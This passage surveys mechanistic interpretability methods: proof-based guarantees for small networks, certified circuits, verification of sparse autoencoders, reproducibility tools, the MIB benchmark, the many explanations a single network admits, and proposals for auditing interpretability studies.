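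Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had explained such networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that includes the observations from both.

Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. If the idealised network puts the right answer ahead by 5, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. Under the new explanation, the lead is also the same for every pair of inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

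The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for roughly half it guaranteed nothing. The researchers found that the explanation was wrong for many of these networks. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues repeated the causal interventions that had been used to test that earlier explanation, this time on a network to which it can't apply, and the results still supported it. A tight bound is much harder to get by accident than favourable intervention results. A useless bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for one, because a correct explanation can be too incomplete to support a proof.

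Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP in a transformer that adds numbers modulo 59. Earlier explanations described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but to check the description, one had to try every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

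Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so a program can bound it by going through the neurons once. A bound counts as a success if the error is smaller than the integral, which is a modest standard. The transformer was also simplified so that its attention pattern never changes.

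All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one set of features. The proof would go through the network layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\, \varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \text{new error at layer } \ell ,$$

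where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible reconstruction error and $K_\ell$ is the most that layer $\ell$ can magnify a difference. Errors can therefore grow as they did in the chain of doubling boxes in the previous section. For the main test model, which has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories, the bound for the whole network is still too loose to be of any use.

The analysis led to a better crosscoder. Part of the new error arises when several features feed the same neuron, because the ReLU of a sum isn't the sum of the ReLUs. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction.

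### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a set of inputs, with everything outside it ablated in one particular way. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits with up to three kinds of guarantee:

- *Input robustness*: the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's for every input in a region, such as all small changes to a few images.
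- *Patching robustness*: the output stays within $\delta$ whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as some input in the region produces them.
- *Minimality*: the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

An ordinary verifier can bound the difference between a network's output and a circuit's if the two are given the same input and treated as one larger network. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if it passes the verifier's check.

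They compared this with a search that tests each removal on sample images. The four networks classify small pictures, handwritten digits and traffic signs, and steer a taxiing aircraft:

| Network | Parts | Sampled circuit: size | Share that is robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
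| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust because of how the search works. Most circuits from the sampled search, which takes less than a second, fail on some input very close to the images the researchers tested. Adding at most about three parts is enough to prevent this.

Patching robustness is relevant to the choice between zero and mean ablation from the first section. Depending on the network, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with one of these ablations remained faithful when the parts outside the circuit could take any value they have in the region. Certifying this robustness took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

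A circuit can contain unnecessary parts even when removing any single part changes its output. Suppose a network computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with three parts. Zeroing either ReLU changes the output, but zeroing both doesn't, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One condition they give that guarantees this property is that any mixture of activations from two inputs in the region must occur on some input. This is a strong requirement, and even the example above violates it, because the two ReLUs always have the same value and a mixture could give them different ones.

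These four networks are tiny. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters and none has more than about 300,000, while GPT-2 small has 124 million. Each guarantee also covers only small changes to the images, usually three at a time, that the researchers used to find the circuit.

### Sparse stand-ins for a language model's layers

A single layer of a language model is easier to verify. Researchers often interpret a layer through a sparse stand-in, either a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream or a transcoder for an MLP. What they learn from the stand-in's features applies to the model only if the stand-in matches the layer.

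Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in *δ-equivalent* to the model at layer $k$ on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}_k$ if, for every $h$ in the set,

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad\text{or, for a transcoder,}\qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h)\rVert_\infty \le \delta .$$

The norm is the size of the largest entry, so no number in the vector may be off by more than $\delta$. δ-equivalence resembles compositional faithfulness with a fixed measure of error. It must hold at every point in the set, whereas the four axioms of Palumbo and colleagues allow a small failure rate.

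To build the set, Ladner and Althoff pick an ambiguous word in a sentence and paraphrase the text before it. They record the word's activation in each version and take the smallest box that contains all the activations. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces all the content words before the ambiguous word, and a major one uses a language model to rewrite the sentence.

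They then searched each box for the point where the stand-in's 20 strongest features differ most from those for the original sentence. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
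| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over layers. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap was 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones. An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share only about two of their 20 features.

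The numbers don't measure what happens on actual paraphrases, because the box also contains combinations of values that no sentence produces. The paper's main example, the word "culture" in a request about growing a sample with laboratory equipment, has the same problem. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing "someone" with "somebody" drops all four biological features out of the top eight. But they found this by searching the box for a point that suppresses those features, and they don't report the features for the reworded sentence. Real paraphrases may therefore change the features less than the table's numbers imply.

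The verifier takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. For GPT-2's autoencoder, it typically certified a $\delta$ below 1 at layer 1, but much larger values in later layers. The errors that the search found also grew, so the verifier's loose bounds alone don't explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to reduce the range of errors that the verifier can't rule out. This lowered the certified $\delta$ by roughly 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9. But the median certified $\delta$ was still about 50, in boxes where the activations typically move by less than 1 from the centre. Retraining also made the autoencoder slightly worse on the original sentences, and in very small boxes (radius 0.01) it raised the median certified $\delta$ from 11 to 30.

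The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20. It computes the range of values that each feature can take in the box, and a feature is guaranteed to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features met this condition.

The stand-in may not be the cause of this. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in's features should change when the model's computation does. δ-equivalence also doesn't show whether the labels people give to features are right.

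The guarantees are also limited because Ladner and Althoff build a separate box for each layer from recorded activations, rather than calculating which activations the input could lead to, which would make the bounds too loose after several layers. A guarantee for layer 6 therefore doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose activation lies outside the box. Ladner and Althoff propose to connect the layers by proving that every possible output of one block fits into the next block's box. So far the outputs don't fit, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small.

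### Does debugging need proofs?

Suppose an engineer traces a harmful output to one component and removes that component. The engineer then wants to know that nothing else in the model can produce the same output, and that the change hasn't broken anything. Both are claims about every input in some range, so no number of successful tests can establish them. In GPT-2 small, other heads take over when the Name Mover heads are removed, which shows that the first claim can fail.

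A proof about a language model could show that a certain component can't activate a certain feature on a defined set of inputs, without covering everything the model might do. Similarly, programmers can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

Proofs are difficult at the scale of current models. Those about whole networks exist only for very small ones, and those about language models cover one layer at a time, with loose bounds. A proof also requires formal definitions of the inputs and the forbidden outcome, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Tests can show that failures are rare on ordinary inputs, which is often enough. They are much weaker evidence when someone is deliberately looking for an input that causes a failure, and a proof would be most valuable in that case.

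AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about software. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used AI to formalise parts of the soundness proof for their own verification method in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. AI could also formalise the general arguments in compact proofs, which people have had to write by hand.

Even once the argument is written, the program still has to run on the network's weights, and for a large network it either takes too long or gives a useless bound. Software is also easier to reason about than a trained network, because programmers wrote it with a structure that a proof can follow. The AI would first have to find that structure in the network, including any reasons why small errors cancel. It could at least try many explanations safely, because a wrong explanation makes a sound program's bound weak but not false.

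## Do formal specifications make results reproducible and comparable?

Few interpretability claims come with a proof, so researchers mostly check one another's results by repeating the experiments. Rerunning the original program shows whether it gives the same numbers, while writing a new one also shows whether the finding depended on details of the original. A stored specification mainly helps with rerunning, but most of the evidence so far comes from studies for which someone wrote a new program.

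### Two studies repeated in Murano

Bayat Makou and colleagues used their pipeline library, Murano, to repeat parts of two published studies, one by Wang and colleagues on the indirect object task and one on how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth.

| Finding | Original study | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that most favour the right name | 9.9, 10.0, 9.6 | the same three |
| Heads that most oppose it | 10.7, 11.10 | the same two |
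| Patching the Name Movers' queries through the S-inhibition heads | has an effect | lowers the score for 9.9 and 10.0, raises it for 9.6 |
| Patching their values in the same way | no effect | no measurable change |
| Adding the truth direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The *S-inhibition heads* come before the Name Movers and, according to Wang and colleagues, stop them from attending to the repeated name. They should therefore affect the Name Movers' queries, which help determine where a head attends, but not their values, which determine what it copies. In Murano, the query patches lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for head 9.9 and 22.8% for head 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for head 9.6.

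The result for 9.6 could mean that the original account is partly wrong, or it could come from a difference in prompts or settings. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one set of prompts and one way of corrupting them, and didn't test how much either choice matters. If both experiments were files in a common format, anyone could list the differences and test the effect of each one.

Mean-ablating all three Name Movers at once barely changed the logit difference, as the first section described. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues, who also found only a small effect.

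For the truth study, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained two kinds of probe on two sets of statements and tested them on six datasets, which gives 24 accuracies to compare with the original ones. The largest difference was 10.53 percentage points, far more than the steering differences of 0.01 and 0.03 might suggest.

The main findings therefore held when the software changed. Murano's developers say they didn't evaluate the separate question of whether it makes studies more reproducible. Researchers could test this directly by giving some groups a Murano pipeline and others only the paper, then comparing how close each group came to the original numbers.

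### Six scores for one circuit

Repeating an experiment is easier than comparing two different ones. As Seth and colleagues point out, Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the kind of ablation, and that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' library, therefore reports up to six diagnostics instead of a single score:

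| Diagnostic | Question |
|---|---|
| Patching | Does the behaviour survive when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a corrupted prompt? |
| Ablation | Does it survive when zeros or averages replace everything outside the circuit? |
| Stability | Do other samples of prompts lead to the same circuit? |
| Robustness | Does the patching score hold up when the prompts change, for example through paraphrasing? |
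| Baselines | Does the circuit beat random circuits of the same size, and ones that keep the largest weights? |
| Generalisation | Does the circuit also work on a related task? |

Seth and colleagues ran six discovery algorithms on GPT-2 small using the indirect object task. EAP-IG and EAP-GP are variants of EAP that average gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit appear among each algorithm's top 15 components.

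| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP scores much better than IBCircuit on patching but much worse on ablation, so reporting only one of these scores could make either method look better. CD-T scores well on both but finds none of the published heads, and 12 of its top 15 components are MLPs.

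High scores are less impressive here than they look because the circuits are large. Seth and colleagues remove only 30% of the model's components, so each circuit keeps 70% of them. Large circuits also raise the stability score, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random selections of 70% would overlap by about 54%.

Seth and colleagues repeated the analysis with EAP-IG on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, changing only the model's name. They used the indirect object task and a task about choosing a later year. The patching scores were all at least 0.91, and the overlap between samples was 80% to 92%. Ablation scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect object task. Gemma's circuit was only 1.2 times as good as a random one of the same size.

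The two scores differed most for a circuit involved in refusing harmful requests in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the patching test, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. Zeroing everything outside the circuit pushed the refusal score for harmful requests below the whole model's score for harmless ones. So the circuit seems to explain refusal in the first test but favour compliance in the second.

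A good score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is useful. Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten different rankings of its components. Rankings with better patching scores tended to leave the model less accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of −0.78). When they instead stored the less important parts at lower precision, accuracy correlated with the ablation score (0.73), but its correlation with the patching score (0.23) could be chance. Fine-tuning only the circuit's weights worked no better than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size. The pruning result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so the relationship may not be negative in general, but it is still a good reason to test a pruned model directly.

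### A benchmark with fixed choices

CircuitKIT shows how much the choices matter but leaves them to the user. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark Muratore and Mathis used to compare PSI with DAS, fixes most of them in advance. It specifies the models, prompts, corrupted prompts and scores, and keeps some test data private. Participants upload their results as files. In the *circuit localisation* track, a file can be just a list of importance scores, one for each component or connection.

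Let $C_k$ be the circuit made of the highest-scoring connections, up to a share $k$ of the total. Its faithfulness $f(C_k)$ is 1 if it gives the same logit difference as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one. MIB combines the results for different sizes in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk .$$

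In practice, it estimates both from about ten circuit sizes. A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, while a low CMD means they behave like the model. The two metrics can conflict because a circuit may leave out heads that work against the right answer, which pushes $f$ above 1. If one method's circuits have $f=1$ at every size and another's have $f=2$, the second has the better CPR (2 against 1) and the first has the better CMD (0 against 1).

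Among the original baselines, EAP-IG did best overall. Later results don't produce a single winner:

- Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on the private test data. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the best or joint best CPR on all three combinations of model and task that its team entered. Another team filtered out connections whose effect changed sign between samples, and did well on CMD. Its scores were mostly within 0.02 of the best EAP-IG variant, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45 against 0.13.
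- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which replaces the gradient calculation in an existing method. Compared with the original baselines on Llama 3.1, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two.
- Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare their method, JuntaLearner, with the one from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training. JuntaLearner is ahead on CMD and behind on CPR. They used the public test data, so their figures don't belong in the same ranking as the competition's.

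Even with everything else fixed, which method is best depends on the metric. Arad and colleagues also note that nobody compared how much computing time the methods needed, and that many entries covered only some of the models.

The benchmark's design also favours some methods. MIB evaluates every circuit by replacing the activations outside it with activations from corrupted prompts. On GPT-2 and the indirect object task, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit, but 0.28 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the first version is closer to the test.

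JuntaLearner deals with another choice, whether later components recompute after a patch. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues let everything recompute, patching the Name Movers as a group lowered GPT-2's logit difference by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. When they held random selections of later components at their old values and averaged the results, the Name Movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. Averaging removes the need to choose which components to freeze, but researchers still have to choose how to draw the random selections. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose new metrics, including the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks. JuntaLearner leads on these too, but the same group proposed both the metrics and the method, so results from other groups would be more convincing.

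In MIB's second track, *causal variable localisation*, participants submit a map from activations to features and a list of the features that hold a given variable, and are scored on interchange intervention accuracy. DAS was the best of the original baselines, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. In the competition, two extensions of DAS raised the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. One was no better than DAS on the carry in addition, and the other has no result there. Arad and colleagues warn that methods with non-linear training could find variables that the model doesn't use, the problem that Sutter and colleagues described.

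MIB also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit, so they could check whether a method gives higher scores to connections inside the circuit than to those outside it. A perfect method gets 1 on this test, and guessing gets about 0.5. Exact patching of each connection, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 and the indirect object task, got 0.28. The researchers ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, and it can miss joint effects because it tests each connection separately. Whatever the reason for the low score, a method that reproduces one model's behaviour well can still be bad at finding the circuit in another.

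### Many explanations for one network

Nobody can run this check on trained models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, and there may be more than one correct circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They searched for explanations in two directions.

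Starting from the network, they tried every subnetwork on its own and kept those that still computed XOR. They then looked for ways to label each remaining neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron has these activations:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" if values above 0.25 count as true, but "and" if the threshold is 0.75. A label can be kept only if the neurons in the next layer can also be labelled consistently with it.

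Researchers started with two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent sets of labels per subnetwork, on average | 535.8 |
| Explanations found by starting from the network | 45,543 |
| Explanations found by starting from two algorithms | 159 |

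Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. The counts leave out trivial variants, such as those that only swap the names of true and false.

They repeated the search on networks for various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

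Two logical inputs allow only four combinations, so an explanation has few cases to get right. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the number stopped falling at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

In language models, researchers can only compare the circuits that different methods find. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers text-grading models with up to 12 billion parameters. Two methods' lists of the 200 most important connections overlapped by 42% on average, compared with at most about 6% by chance. The partial overlap could mean that several circuits do the same job, or that one or both methods are inaccurate. The small networks provide stronger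 evidence because Méloux and colleagues checked each explanation exactly.

Each of the 45,543 explanations is precise enough to store as a program, so two groups could each reproduce a different one perfectly. Formalisation makes this problem visible, since nobody could count prose explanations this way, but choosing among the 45,543 takes a further criterion. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test.

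They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to predict or control a network's behaviour, any explanation that does so is good enough. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know which neurons to remove, because the explanations place the computation in different parts of the network.

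### The group-operations dispute

Researchers have disagreed about the networks from the previous section that learn to combine rearrangements of objects. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks instead use *cosets*, which are families of related rearrangements.

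*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute as its main example. Both papers had passed peer review, but readers couldn't compare their conclusions because the experiments used different methods. Only the third explanation, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, showed that each account was partly right.

A common format would have made the differences in method easier to spot, but it probably wouldn't have settled the dispute, because interventions can also support a wrong explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues instead used proofs, which required a formal version of each explanation, not just of each experiment.

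### Proposals for auditing

Lan and colleagues want researchers to be able to audit interpretability studies in a standard way, so that someone deciding whether to rely on a result has more to go on than peer review. Their proposal has three parts:

- *A shared platform* would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms, which researchers now often leave in forum comments and chat servers. In one such comment, a researcher had retested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.
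- *Shared guidelines* would grow out of these discussions. For activation patching, an auditor might record the exact model, tokeniser, random seeds and code version, then check that the corrupted prompts are still fluent and really do change the answer. Biologists have had a similar standard since 2001 for reporting experiments that measure gene activity.
- *Claim tracing* would link each claim to the particular plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, everyone following the claim would get a warning.

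To work out how strongly the evidence supports a claim, Lan and colleagues suggest Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system of weighted rules in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1. For example, a rule might be "if a circuit is faithful and each of its parts is necessary, it is minimal". If these three statements have truth values $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the rule has weight $w$, breaking it costs

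$$w \max(0,\; A + B - 1 - C).$$

With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.8$, there is no penalty as long as $C$ is at least 0.7. If a new experiment lowers $A$ to 0.4, that threshold falls to 0.2. The system chooses the values that minimize the total penalty over all rules.

The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on the weights and on the values people enter. The system could learn its weights from past studies, but this works best when someone knows which claims turned out to be true, and nobody knows this for circuits in real models. Lan and colleagues treat the scores as suggestions for people to check.

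One objection is that it is too early for standards because researchers still disagree about what good practice is. Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from starting without rules, but think researchers have now learned enough to write some down. Their guidelines could be revised at any time, like a Wikipedia page. The results in this section partly support the objection. For instance, a rule that every study must report a patching score would have favoured EAP-GP over IBCircuit for no good reason. It is much safer to require researchers to state which ablation they used.

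Another objection is that standards restrict researchers and discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should cover only the minimum and be backed by evidence, and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary. This approach depends on enough people taking part, and the platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

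Lan and colleagues argue that judging a steering vector by whether it works, without auditing the explanation behind it, still requires someone to define "works" and check that the test resembles real use.

Tracing every claim by hand would take too long, so Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents follow the chains of evidence and rerun the code, with people checking the results. Bai and colleagues built an AI evaluator that already does part of this. It agreed with human experts much less often when it couldn't run a study's code, which is a good reason to publish code that runs. Bai and colleagues didn't compare ordinary scripts with typed pipelines or configuration files, so their study doesn't show whether a more formal record would help an auditor further.
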